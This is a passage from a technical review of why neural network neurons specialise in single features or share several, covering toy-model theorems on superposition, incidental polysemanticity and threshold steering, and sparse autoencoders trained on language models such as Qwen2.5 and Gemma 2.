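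A step on input i alone multiplies c_i by 1 + η(2 − c_i² − ‖w‖²) and every other weight by 1 − ηc_i². The larger c_i is, the more the step therefore shrinks the other weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.4 and a step size of 0.2, one step on each input raises the ratio between the weights from 2 to between 2.03 and 2.09, depending on the order. Repeating these steps many times leaves only one weight.

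The general result was still a conjecture in 2022. *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (Ghosh, Ha and colleagues, 2023) proved it for randomly drawn batches of any size below N, so leaving out a single input at each step is enough. The proof treats the logarithm of the ratio between the largest weight and the sum of the others as a random walk. Some draws raise it and others lower it, but once one weight dominates, it rises on average by at least about η²/(2N) per step, so the ratio eventually goes to infinity. This drift is proportional to the square of the step size, so halving the step size makes it about four times slower.

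Sampling noise also affects which feature the neuron specialises in. In one of the paper's examples, the weights start at 0.10 and 0.08 and the step size is 0.25. An early draw of an input multiplies its weight by about 1.5, so a single extra draw of the second input can overturn the first's initial lead. In the run shown, the neuron specialised in the second input. When the two inputs alternated in a fixed order, starting with the first, it specialised in the first. Since the neuron specialised even without random sampling, specialisation comes from using the inputs separately.

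### What separates averaging from specialising

The table sets these results beside Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem. Every row describes a proved result.

| Setting | Features per input | Labels | Neuron's response | Neurons after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | several | two classes | ReLU, threshold raised on a schedule | singleton neurons for every feature, most others idle |
| Li and colleagues | one | two classes | ReLU, threshold stays near zero | class averages |
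| Li and colleagues | one | every cluster | ReLU, each neuron wired to one cluster's output | all singleton neurons |
| Min and Vidal | one | two classes | power above 2, no threshold | singleton neurons for every cluster |
| Ghosh and colleagues, full batch | one | none | ReLU, no threshold | a mixture set by the initial weights |
| Ghosh and colleagues, smaller batches | one | none | ReLU, no threshold | one singleton neuron |

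The table isolates only the effect of batch size, because the last two rows are the only pair that differ in a single respect. Min and Vidal's neurons specialise even though each input has one feature and there are only two labels, so neither condition alone explains averaging. The effect of cluster labels is less certain, because Li and colleagues' theorem changes the wiring as well as the labels.

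A high enough threshold should prevent averaging, because averaging depends on each neuron firing on every input of its class, but this is an inference. Suppose a neuron's initial weight on one cluster is twice the typical size and its weight on another is zero. With a threshold of 2.8 times the typical size, it would fire on about 21 per cent of inputs from the first cluster and 0.3 per cent from the second, so the first weight would grow much faster. The threshold could have this effect only if the training steps were small compared with the initial weights, whereas in Li and colleagues' setting the first step overwrites the initial differences.

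The data may also matter because they determine whether averaging features is accurate enough. In Allen-Zhu and Li's task, a classifier that adds up all the features also adds up too much noise to be accurate. In the clustered task, the noise in each total is about 0.03 and the signal is 1, so an averaging network already classifies almost every input correctly, and the loss provides little pressure to separate the features. No theorem here tests this explanation separately.

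Small batches would probably not stop the ReLU classifier's neurons from averaging features. In the autoencoder, strengthening one feature weakens the others, but in the classifier, a step on one cluster barely changes the weights on perpendicular clusters, and the error signal later corrects any imbalance. Min and Vidal's 2024 experiments support this inference, since their ReLU neurons learned class averages even when trained in batches of 100. Batch size can matter in other classifiers, however. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) shows that for some methods that rescale each gradient, training on one example at a time can lead to a different solution from full-batch training. Momentum, which averages recent gradients, can restore the full-batch solution.

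The update rule also affects whether neurons average clusters or separate them. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves this for ReLU networks trained on two positive clusters and one negative cluster in a plane. Under gradient descent, every positive neuron turns towards the average of the two positive centres. The paper also studies a simplified form of Adam, a popular training algorithm, that moves every weight by the same amount and takes only the direction of change from the gradient. Under this rule, positive neurons split into two groups, one on the side of each positive cluster, according to their initial direction. In the plotted example, each group ends up about 8 degrees from its cluster's centre. The neurons settle on diagonals between the coordinate axes, so the close match depends on how the clusters lie relative to those axes.

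Averaging can also become stable when features overlap. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* considers k target directions that all have the same cosine with one another. It proves that the average of these directions is a saddle point, which a neuron can leave, when the cosine is below c/(c + k) for a constant c. Above that threshold, the average is a minimum, and a neuron that reaches it stays there. The threshold shrinks roughly as 1/k, so with more features, the directions must be closer to perpendicular for neurons to separate them.

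## Reconstructing sparse features: when two features share a neuron

A network trained to reproduce its input has to represent as many features as it can, whereas a classifier needs only those that help it predict the label. The features therefore compete for neurons in the reconstructing network. Two of them can end up sharing a neuron because the network has too few neurons or because the random initial weights happen to lead the same neuron to learn both.

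### Too few neurons

Sharing can lower the error because sparse features rarely occur together. In the smallest example that Elhage and colleagues analysed, a network reconstructs two features from a single stored number. Each feature is present with probability p, and its value, z_1 or z_2, is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 when it is present and is 0 otherwise. The network can store feature 1 and ignore feature 2, or it can store the difference z_1 − z_2 and output ReLU(z_1 − z_2) for feature 1 and ReLU(z_2 − z_1) for feature 2. With the second option, both outputs are correct when only one feature is present, because the ReLU replaces the negative value with zero. When both are present, their values partly cancel.

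If the network ignores feature 2 and always outputs that feature's average value, the average squared error is p/3 − p²/4. If the two features share a neuron, it is p²/3, because errors arise only when both features are present. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the error is about 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without.

A hidden ReLU neuron can't output negative numbers, so it needs a different code. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five hidden ReLU neurons to reproduce ten features. An error on each feature counted three quarters as much as an error on the one before it, which made the first features the most important. As the features became rarer, the neurons went from representing one feature each to representing several:

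| Chance that a feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Mixed neurons | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the second row, two neurons represent three features with a binary code. One feature activates the first neuron, another activates the second, and the third activates both. In the last row, each feature activates its own pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs.

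Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each level of sparsity and showed the one with the lowest loss, so these solutions are close to the best for each level. They say that typical solutions were often similar.

As Elhage and colleagues point out, the task also has a weakness, because copying an input doesn't require a hidden ReLU. If the neurons have adjustable thresholds, training lowers them until every neuron fires all the time and behaves linearly. The researchers therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which does require the ReLU. One feature then needs two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

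With 100 features and 40 neurons, such a network could handle only 20 features without sharing neurons. When features were present at least 30 per cent of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10 per cent, a few neurons were slightly mixed. At 0.1 per cent, where two or more features occur together in only about one input in 200, all of the neurons were highly mixed.

In between, both kinds of neuron existed in the same network. The most important features tended to have their own neurons, while a few other neurons each represented many unimportant features. Many neurons had a large weight on one feature and smaller weights on one or more others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would mistake it for a singleton neuron.

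Some neurons shared features unequally. One pattern protects the first feature from errors and concentrates them on the second. The neuron has input weights of 2 and −½ on the two features, and output weights of ½ and 2. When the first feature has strength 1, the neuron correctly outputs 1 for it but also adds 4 to the second feature's output. When the second feature has strength −1, the neuron adds only ¼ to the first feature's output. A separate neuron subtracts a large amount from the second output when the first feature is present, and the output ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

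### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain why some features share while others don't. Let u_j be the list of feature j's weights on the m neurons. They define the feature's capacity as

C_j = ⟨u_j, u_j⟩² / (⟨u_j, u_1⟩² + … + ⟨u_j, u_d⟩²).

A feature whose weights are perpendicular to those of every other feature has a capacity of 1. Two features stored as opposite signs of one number have a capacity of ½ each. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, the number of dimensions available.

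The best way to divide this capacity among features depends on how much the loss falls when a feature gets slightly more of it. If several features share dimensions at the optimum, this benefit must be the same for all of them, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets its own dimension if its benefit is above this shared value even at full capacity, and gets no capacity if its benefit is below that value even at zero capacity.

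Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network whose neurons square their weighted inputs. The network has to compute v_1x_1² + … + v_dx_d² with fewer neurons than features, where v_j is the importance of feature j. The features are independent and have mean zero and variance one. The solution depends on their kurtosis κ, the average of x_j⁴, which is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. For some cut-off λ, set by the number of neurons:

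- features with v_j above λ get a full dimension,
- features with v_j below 2λ/(κ − 1) get none,
- features in between share.

If κ is 3 or less, no features share a neuron. For a feature that is nonzero with probability p and then takes one of two opposite values with equal probability, κ is 1/p, so sharing begins when p falls below a third. At p = 0.05, two features that share a neuron can differ in importance by a factor of up to 9.5, and at p = 0.01 by a factor of nearly 50. Scherlis and colleagues also examined six features and three neurons. If all six features are equally important, each gets half a dimension. A feature 2.5 times as important as the other five gets a full dimension however sparse the features are.

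But a feature with a full dimension to itself doesn't necessarily have its own neuron. Rotating all the neurons' weights together doesn't change the squaring network's output, so a feature can have a capacity of 1 and still be spread over several neurons. Capacity determines which features must overlap, but not whether the others line up with neurons.

### Enough neurons, but an accident at the start

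Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that mixed neurons can persist even after m reaches d, so a shortage of neurons is not their only cause. They called this incidental polysemanticity. A preliminary report from the same project, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the model and the counts.

The network has at least as many neurons as features, uses the same weights to read its input and write its output, and has no thresholds. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. The hidden neurons are linear, so their values can be negative, and only the output passes through a ReLU. The network reconstructs feature j perfectly if the feature's weight vector u_j has length 1 and no other feature's weight vector has a positive dot product with it. Giving each feature its own neuron satisfies this, but two features can also share a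 neuron if one has weight 1 and the other has weight −1.

Training also includes an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the neurons' absolute values. This penalty gives the linear hidden layer a privileged basis and makes the neurons compete for each feature. Ignoring the other features and a constant factor, feature j's weight on neuron i changes at the rate

(1 − ‖u_j‖²) · u_ji − λ · sign(u_ji),

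where λ is now the strength of the penalty. The first term strengthens every weight in proportion to its size, while the second shrinks them all by the same amount. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖u_j‖²) in absolute value grow and the others shrink.

For example, if the cut-off is 0.05, a weight of 0.08 grows three times as fast as one of 0.06, and a weight of 0.04 shrinks. As the weak weights vanish, the cut-off rises and larger weights fall below it and shrink too, until usually only the neuron with the largest initial weight is left. This takes time of order 1/λ. In Allen-Zhu and Li's classifier, a neuron's initial weights determine which features it can win. Here the competition picks a neuron for each feature, and it can pick the same neuron for two features.

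When two features share a neuron, the result depends on the signs of their weights. If the signs match, each feature produces a false output for the other. Training shrinks both weights, and at least one of the features loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the false output is negative and the output ReLU removes it. The loss is then exactly as low as it would be with two separate neurons, so training does not push the features onto separate neurons.

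### Counting shared neurons

Suppose each feature picks a neuron at random. Any two features pick the same one with probability 1/m, and there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of pairs that share is

d(d − 1)/(2m).

For 256 features, this gives about 128 pairs when there are 256 neurons and 8 when there are 4,096. Half of these pairs should have opposite signs and keep sharing a neuron, which leaves about 64 and 4 pairs. *Incidental polysemanticity* reports experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of mixed neurons fell in proportion to 1/m and was fairly close to the predicted d²/(4m).

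The agreement at 256 neurons may seem surprising, because three or more features often pick the same neuron at that width, and the features that lose a neuron have to go somewhere else. A slightly different count allows for this. Each neuron has two places, one for a positive weight and one for a negative weight, and each place can hold one feature. If 256 features occupy 256 of the 512 places at random, both places are full in about 64 neurons. Another 128 neurons hold one feature, and 64 hold none. The same count gives the other rows of this table:

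| Neurons | Pairs that first pick the same neuron | Neurons shared in the end | Features with a neuron of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 88% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 97% |

Adding neurons reduces sharing, but the network needs about d²/4 neurons for d features to bring the expected number of shared neurons down to one. For 256 features, that is 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature. The preliminary report suggests, but does not test, splitting shared neurons instead. This would involve copying the neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and continuing training, in the hope that each copy would keep one feature.

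The result depends on features never occurring together. If two features with opposite signs on one neuron are both present at full strength, they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. In the discussion below the report, a reader predicted that mixed neurons would become much rarer if features appeared independently and often enough to coincide. One of the researchers agreed that the assumption mattered but argued that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice.

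Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the hidden neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity, so the L1 penalty is not essential either. This makes the cause of a mixed neuron harder to identify in a trained network because, as Shi and colleagues note, we can't tell why a neuron is mixed from its responses alone.

### Steering training towards one feature per neuron

A better starting point might prevent mixed neurons. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested this on a harder reconstruction task in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection and trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer to recover them. An average input contained eight features. They classified neurons by their responses rather than their weights. They presented the features one at a time and counted a neuron as having a single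 feature if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of its total response.

Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss when trained with different step sizes, but small steps produced many mixed neurons while large steps produced mostly single-feature ones. With the largest steps, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one neuron of their own and five had two. The other four had neurons that fell just short of the criterion for single-feature neurons.

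The single-feature neurons had clearly positive thresholds, while the most mixed ones had negative thresholds. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every threshold near 1, high enough that no neuron fired. Because there is no gradient when no neuron fires, they added a weight decay that slowly lowered the thresholds until neurons began to respond, then switched it off for the second half of training. The networks developed mostly single-feature neurons at every step size. The starting threshold hardly mattered as long as it was above about √p, which is 0.125 when each feature is present in one input in 64. Like Allen-Zhu and Li's threshold, which rises during training, this falling threshold keeps neurons from firing on weak matches while the features are emerging.

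The cost in loss depended on the width of the network:

- With 16 to 128 neurons, the steered networks had the same loss as the others.
- With 256 to 512 neurons, their loss was slightly higher.
- With more than 512 neurons, their loss was lower.

The method thus had a downside only when the network had no more neurons than features, and even then not at the smallest widths. At best, an L1 penalty on the neurons' activity produced about as many single-feature neurons as the method did, but with a higher task loss.

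An L1 penalty helps here, but it leads to shared neurons in Lecomte and colleagues' model. With 512 features and 1,024 neurons, their formula would predict about 64 shared neurons. Either of two differences could make sharing less stable in Jermyn and colleagues' model. Its neurons can't represent two features with opposite signs, because a ReLU neuron is never negative. Its inputs also contain several features at once, so confusing two features causes errors. Neither study varied these differences separately.

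Even the steered networks kept a group of highly mixed neurons, about as many as the compressed input had dimensions: 33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128. Together, these neurons compute a linear correction that adjusts the confidence of the network's output. Some mixed neurons are therefore useful, rather than left over from a poor start to training.

Mixing also increased as features became more frequent, the opposite of what Elhage and colleagues observed. In their networks, sharing a neuron did more harm when features were frequent. In Jermyn and colleagues' task, the features already overlap in the compressed input, and when too many are present at once, a neuron can no longer separate them. When an average input contained twice as many features as the compressed input had dimensions, almost no single-feature neurons remained.

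The method was less reliable when the network had to output absolute values. Networks with more single-feature neurons had a lower loss on that task, so the better solution was also easier to interpret. But to find that solution reliably, training needed large steps or a slower decay of the thresholds as well as a high starting threshold.

### When one neuron per variable is optimal

Neuroscience theorists have asked when a network should have one neuron per variable, whether or not training would find that solution. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) gives the usual answer: if activity can't be negative and uses energy, the best code gives each neuron just one variable. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) proved exactly when this holds for one kind of autoencoder.

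The inputs are linear mixtures of several variables, which correspond to features here. The hidden neurons are linear, but their outputs cannot be negative. The network must reconstruct its input perfectly while keeping the squared activity and squared weights as small as possible.

The constraint matters because every neuron needs a baseline high enough to keep its output from going below zero. Suppose two variables with mean zero range from −1 to 1 along perpendicular directions of equal length. If each variable has its own neuron, each neuron needs a baseline of 1, and the squared baselines sum to 2. Alternatively, one neuron can represent (s_1 + s_2)/√2 and the other (s_1 − s_2)/√2. This mixed pair has the same weight penalty and the same total variation in activity, so the comparison depends only on the baselines.

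If the variables can take any combination of values, the lowest value of each mixed neuron is −√2, and the squared baselines add up to 4, a higher total than for separate neurons. But if the variables are never extreme together, so that |s_1| + |s_2| is at most 1, the lowest value is only −1/√2. The squared baselines then add up to 1, so the mixed pair has the lower total.

Sparse features that are either absent or present at strength 1 favour separate neurons, because these can stay at zero most of the time. If two features are each present in 5 per cent of inputs, the total average squared activity of separate neurons is 0.10. For a pair of neurons that mixes the two features, it is 0.60, because the neuron that represents the difference between them needs a permanent baseline.

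The theorem turns this comparison into a condition on the range of the data. The smallest convex region containing all observed combinations of variables must enclose a certain ellipsoid and touch it only along the variables' axes. If and only if this holds, every neuron in the optimal network depends on at most one variable and every variable has at least one neuron. The ellipsoid depends on the variables' correlations and lowest values, and on how much their directions overlap in the input. Overlap can make mixing optimal for variables that would otherwise have separate neurons, or do the reverse.

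The theorem describes the optimum but doesn't show that gradient descent reaches it. Dorrell and colleagues prove that their problem has no false optima when there are more neurons than data points and the quantities being adjusted are the similarities between the network's responses to different inputs. Gradient descent adjusts weights instead, usually with far fewer neurons. Their numerical solutions for small examples did match the theorem.

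Even a single variable doesn't always get a single neuron. It may be cheaper to use two, one for values above a reference point and one for values below it, as some cells in the retina do. For a variable I that is never negative, Dorrell and colleagues show that one kind of neuron is enough if

probability that I = 0 > (average of I)² / (average of I²).

For a feature that is either absent or present at strength 1, this means it must be present less than half the time. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, found the same limit of one half under a weak L1 penalty, whatever the feature's strengths. With that penalty, the best reference point is the median. If the feature is absent more than half the time, the median is zero and no values lie below it, so the second neuron isn't needed.

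### Features that occur together

In Lecomte and colleagues' model, two features can share a neuron because they never occur together. Under an L1 penalty, features can also share a neuron because they often occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that sharing depends on how often two features are present at once, not on whether they are correlated. Two independent features that are each present in 60 per cent of inputs occur together in 36 per cent of inputs, although their correlation is zero. Two features that are present in the same 1 per cent of inputs are perfectly correlated but occur together in only 1 per cent of inputs.

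Dorrell shows that nested features are especially unstable. If "labrador" is present only when "dog" is, an optimal solution can't contain a separate neuron for each, unless both have the same output direction. It can instead contain one neuron for labradors and another for all other dogs, since the two never fire together. Each neuron then has a clear meaning, but no single neuron represents "dog".

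Extra neurons can also make one neuron per feature less favourable. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions are both present at strength 1, and every neuron's output weights have length 1. Two singleton neurons need a total activity of 2 to reconstruct the input, while a single neuron pointing along the combined direction needs only √2, so the L1 penalty is lower when the combination has its own neuron. Dorrell notes that with unlimited neurons, one of the optimal solutions has a separate neuron for every data point.

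## Sparse autoencoders: matching a neuron's firing rate to a feature

People who want to interpret a large language model usually can't retrain it so that its neurons stop sharing features. Instead, they often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the model's internal activity using neurons that should each respond to one feature. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that one training method, which controls how often each neuron fires, gives every feature its own neuron, provided the data follow a simple model and the autoencoder is extremely wide.

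### Reconstructing another network's activity

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of n numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. This list is the input x to the sparse autoencoder. The hidden layer has m neurons, usually many more than n, and the output is

a_1 h_1(x) w_1 + … + a_m h_m(x) w_m, where h_i(x) is neuron i's ReLU output, as before.

In this version, neuron i uses the same weight vector w_i to detect a feature and to rebuild it. Training reduces the squared difference between the output and x.

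A sparse autoencoder has to keep most neurons silent, because a network this wide could otherwise copy its input without separating any features. One common method is the L1 penalty described earlier, but it also makes the active neurons' outputs too small. Another method, TopK, keeps the K most active neurons for each input and sets the rest to zero. It uses the same K for every input, even though some inputs contain more features than others.

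Chen and colleagues assume the sparse coding model without noise, x = Mz, where at most s of the strengths z_j are nonzero and none are negative. There can be more features than dimensions, so the feature directions may overlap, in which case even a neuron that points exactly along M_j has some weight on other features. They therefore count a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some neuron is high enough. In the simplest version of their model, each input contains s randomly chosen features, each with strength 1/√s, so a given feature occurs in a fraction f = s/d of inputs.

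### How often a neuron should fire

An ideal singleton neuron fires exactly when its feature is present, so its firing rate p equals the feature's frequency f. Chen and colleagues asked whether, conversely, a neuron will learn a feature of frequency f if training keeps its firing rate near f. They trained networks on synthetic data with three features per input and adjusted the thresholds to hold every neuron at a chosen rate.

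The neurons learned single features only within a band of firing rates around or above f. The band was wide when the space had many dimensions relative to the number of features, and narrow when it had few. The 2026 conference version of the paper calls this effect neuron resonance.

Their theory predicts a similar band. Up to constants and slowly varying factors, p should lie between f and the smaller of √f and n·f, where n is the dimension of the space. With 65,536 features and f of about 1 in 65,536, the upper limit is 1 in 256 if the space has at least 256 dimensions, but only 1 in 4,096 if it has 16. The √f limit applies when s, the number of features per input, is large. When s is three, the theorem's upper limit is only about d^(−2/3), or 1 in 1,600 here.

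### Adjusting thresholds by feedback

Nobody knows in advance how often each feature occurs in a language model, so Chen and colleagues divide the neurons into groups with different target firing rates, each lower than the last by a constant factor. With ten groups, for example, the targets might run from 10 per cent of inputs down to 0.1 per cent. Groups with high targets can learn common features such as "cat", and groups with low targets rare ones such as "marmoset".

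Gradient descent adjusts the weights but not the thresholds. About every 50 training steps, the algorithm, called Group Bias Adaptation, checks how often each neuron has fired:

- If a neuron has fired more often than its target, the algorithm raises its threshold by 1 per cent of the largest excess over the threshold that the neuron has recently reached.
- If it has fired on fewer than one input in a million, the algorithm lowers its threshold by 1 per cent of the group's average for the same quantity.
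- Otherwise, the threshold stays the same.

The target rate is therefore a ceiling. A neuron that fires at a hundredth of its target rate keeps the same threshold, so the algorithm doesn't force firing rates to match feature frequencies. The thresholds here depend on how often each neuron fires, whereas those in earlier sections rose or fell on a fixed schedule.

### The starting advantage

The recovery theorem covers a simpler algorithm with one group of neurons and a fixed threshold. Its proof begins by finding a neuron with suitable random initial weights for each feature. Chen and colleagues scale the weights so that a neuron's initial weight on any feature follows a standard normal distribution. They then split the m neurons at random into d groups and match each feature with the neuron in its group that has the largest weight on that feature.

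By the same tail argument as for lucky neurons, the largest of m/d random weights is close to

√(2 ln(m/d)).

The proof of this step assumes at least d² neurons. With 1,000 features and a million neurons, each assigned neuron has a weight of about 3.7 on its own feature.

This doesn't yet mean that the neuron favours that feature. Its weights on the other 999 features are ordinary random draws, and the proof shows only that none of them exceeds about 2√(ln d), or 5.3, in any assigned neuron. The weight on the assigned feature is the largest of m/d draws, and its strongest competitor is the largest of d − 1 draws. The assigned feature therefore leads with probability

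(m/d) / (m/d + d − 1).

With d² neurons, this is about 50 per cent. With d³ neurons, a billion in this example, it is 99.9 per cent, so about one of the 1,000 features still has a neuron that initially favours a different feature. Chen and colleagues therefore require m to be much larger than d³ to conclude that each assigned neuron aligns only with its own feature.

### From a small lead to a single feature

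The assigned neuron also has to fire when its feature appears. In this model, a neuron's weighted input roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a firing rate of p requires a threshold of about √(2 ln(1/p)). The feature appears with strength 1/√s, so it adds 1/√s times the neuron's weight on it to that input. For the feature to pass the threshold on its own, the neuron's initial weight on it must be at least √s times the threshold.

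Once this condition holds, the neuron can learn quickly. In the proof, the output weights are so small that the network's reconstruction is negligible and the neurons don't affect one another. At each step, the algorithm moves a neuron's weight vector towards the sum of the inputs on which the neuron fires, weighted by how strongly it responds, and then rescales the vector to length one. In the simplest case, the steps are so large that this sum replaces the old vector.

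A rough calculation shows why the firing rate matters. Let q be the cosine similarity between the neuron and its feature, and let the feature's direction have length √n. Inputs that contain the feature all push the neuron the same way, and together they contribute about f·n·q in the feature's direction. The neuron also fires on other inputs, which contain many different features that mostly cancel out. What remains is a contribution of about p in the neuron's old direction, because only inputs that point partly that way make it fire. This gives

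1/q_new ≈ 1 + (p / (f·n)) · (1/q_old),

which is the recursion in the proof without noise and slowly varying factors.

Suppose there are 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with three features per input, and a neuron fires five times as often as its feature occurs. The factor p/(f·n) is then 0.005. If q starts at 0.16, it rises to 0.97 after one step and to more than 0.99 after two. With only ten dimensions, the factor would be 0.5, and q would level off at 0.5. So a neuron's firing rate has to match its feature's frequency more closely when many features share few dimensions.

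### Why the proof needs so many neurons

The firing condition determines the width. A normal distribution's tail shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance from zero, so requiring a weight √s times as large raises the necessary number of draws to the power s. The theorem needs about

m = d · p^(−s)

neurons. With three features per input, this is d³ at the highest firing rate the theorem allows and d⁴ at a rate of 1/d. With five features per input, it is at least d⁴.

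Allen-Zhu and Li's supervised theorem requires only d^(1+c) neurons for a small constant c, and Wen and Li's contrastive one requires d^1.01. For 1,000 features, d^1.01 is about 1,072 neurons, whereas d³ is a billion. Two differences account for much of the gap. First, features in Allen-Zhu and Li's classifier sometimes appear at full strength, which is enough to select a neuron, whereas every appearance in Chen and colleagues' simplest model has strength 1/√s. Second, Chen and colleagues' proof considers only m/d candidates for each feature's neuron instead of all m, which raises the required number of neurons by another factor of d.

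Chen and colleagues' experiments needed far fewer neurons. In one setting, with 384 features, three features per input and a target rate of 1 per cent, the formula gives 384 million neurons, but they used 1,024. They attribute the difference to interactions that the proof removes. With output weights of ordinary size, a neuron that has learned a feature also reconstructs it, so the remaining error no longer contains that feature and does little to push other neurons toward it. The required width still grew roughly exponentially with the number of features per input.

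The theorem also guarantees only one good neuron per feature. In a network of d³ neurons, these make up 1/d² of the total, and the theorem doesn't cover what the others learn.

### Features that the proof excludes

The proof assumes that the feature directions are random and that all features are about equally common. It also assumes that any two features occur together in far fewer than 1/√d of the inputs that contain either one. This limit seems to matter in practice, since in an experiment with 256 features, where 1/√d is 1/16, recovery dropped sharply as the overlap approached that level.

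Features in language often overlap much more than this. For example, every labrador is also a dog. Chen and colleagues give a minimal example in which the only inputs are a + b and a − b. Two neurons that point along these combinations reconstruct the data perfectly, so learning a and b separately would not lower the loss. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone can't separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions.

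Unequal feature frequencies are less of a problem for the grouped algorithm than for the single-group version. When half of the features were rarer than the rest, the single-group version's recovery fell substantially once the rare features occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. The grouped version still learned a good share of the rare features when this ratio was below 0.1. Grouping had no clear effect when the features differed in strength instead of frequency.

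### Tests with known features

The 2026 version adds a test in which half of the inputs contain three features and half contain 20, drawn from 128 features in 42 dimensions. Each network has 8,192 neurons. The table gives the share of features that at least one neuron matched at two levels of cosine similarity.

| Training method | Similarity of at least 0.8 | Similarity of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
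| Grouped, targets from 0.1% to 50% | 100% | 100% |
| TopK, K = 20 | 100% | 98% |
| TopK, K = 30 | 98% | 24% |
| TopK, K = 50 | 95% | 23% |
| Grouped, targets from 0.1% to 1% | 38% | 4% |

TopK did well only when K equalled the number of features in the denser inputs. The grouped method worked without that number but needed a suitable range of targets. Each feature occurs in about 9 per cent of inputs, so in the last row even the highest target was too low, and the result was worse than TopK's at every tested K.

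### Tests on language models

Chen and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders with about 66,000 neurons on three layers of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using text from GitHub and Wikipedia. For these tests, they replaced the ReLU with a function that outputs the full weighted input once it passes the threshold, instead of only the excess. The proof doesn't cover this function. With the same share of neurons active, the grouped method reconstructed the model's activity about as accurately as TopK and more accurately than an L1 penalty or a single group.

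They then compared networks trained from six random seeds, which set the initial weights. With the grouped method, 0.37 per cent of neurons matched a neuron in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 0.32 per cent for TopK. The difference was consistent across pairs of runs but small, about 240 neurons instead of 210 in a network of 66,000. By most measures, the L1 penalty gave more consistent neurons than either method. The grouped method did better than the L1 penalty only among the 0.05 per cent of neurons with the highest peak activity, or about 30 neurons.

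They compared the grouped method with six other kinds of sparse autoencoder on another language model, Gemma 2 2B, using a standard set of tests. Each network had about 300 to 470 neurons active at a time. The grouped method was best on four of the nine measures. The table shows some of its strongest and weakest results.

| Measure | Grouped method | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.902 | 0.871 |
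| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Share of neurons in use | 0.970 | 0.918 |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.296 | 0.332 |
| Changing one class without affecting others | 0.184 | 0.312 |

Absorption occurs when a specific neuron fires in place of a more general one. For example, a neuron for words that begin with L may not fire on "lion" because another neuron responds to that word. The low absorption score is encouraging, but the method did worse when activity was sparser. With about 133 neurons active at a time, its score for removing a misleading cue fell to 0.107, while the best alternative scored 0.391. When the researchers tried to make the activity even sparser, more than half of the neurons stopped firing altogether.

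### Different seeds, different features

The low agreement between runs is a general problem for sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK networks on the same data in the same order, varying only the seed. They paired the two networks' neurons one to one, once by input weights and once by output weights. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave the same pair, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

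By this measure, two networks with about 33,000 neurons, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. Networks with 131,000 neurons trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Even in a comparison of nine Pythia networks, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical network appeared in none of the others. The proportions of shared features are much higher than Chen and colleagues', partly because the similarity cut-off is lower, though the models and training data also differ.

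Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while more neurons or more active neurons per input reduced it. Networks trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK networks. Many features that appeared in only one run still had a clear meaning, so a single run probably misses some interpretable features. The neurons that fired most often tended to recur in every run, but many unshared neurons fired more often than the average shared one.

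In the lottery picture from Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, a different random start changes which neuron learns a feature, but every feature still gets a neuron. In language models, a different start also seems to change which features the network finds. Either each run finds only part of a fixed set of features, or the activity can be divided into features in more than one way.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested whether more data would help. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, though not the grouped method, and compared each with a version trained on 500 million tokens. For one kind of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token version at 5 million. An autoencoder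 can therefore reconstruct activity well with much less data than it needs to learn reproducible features.

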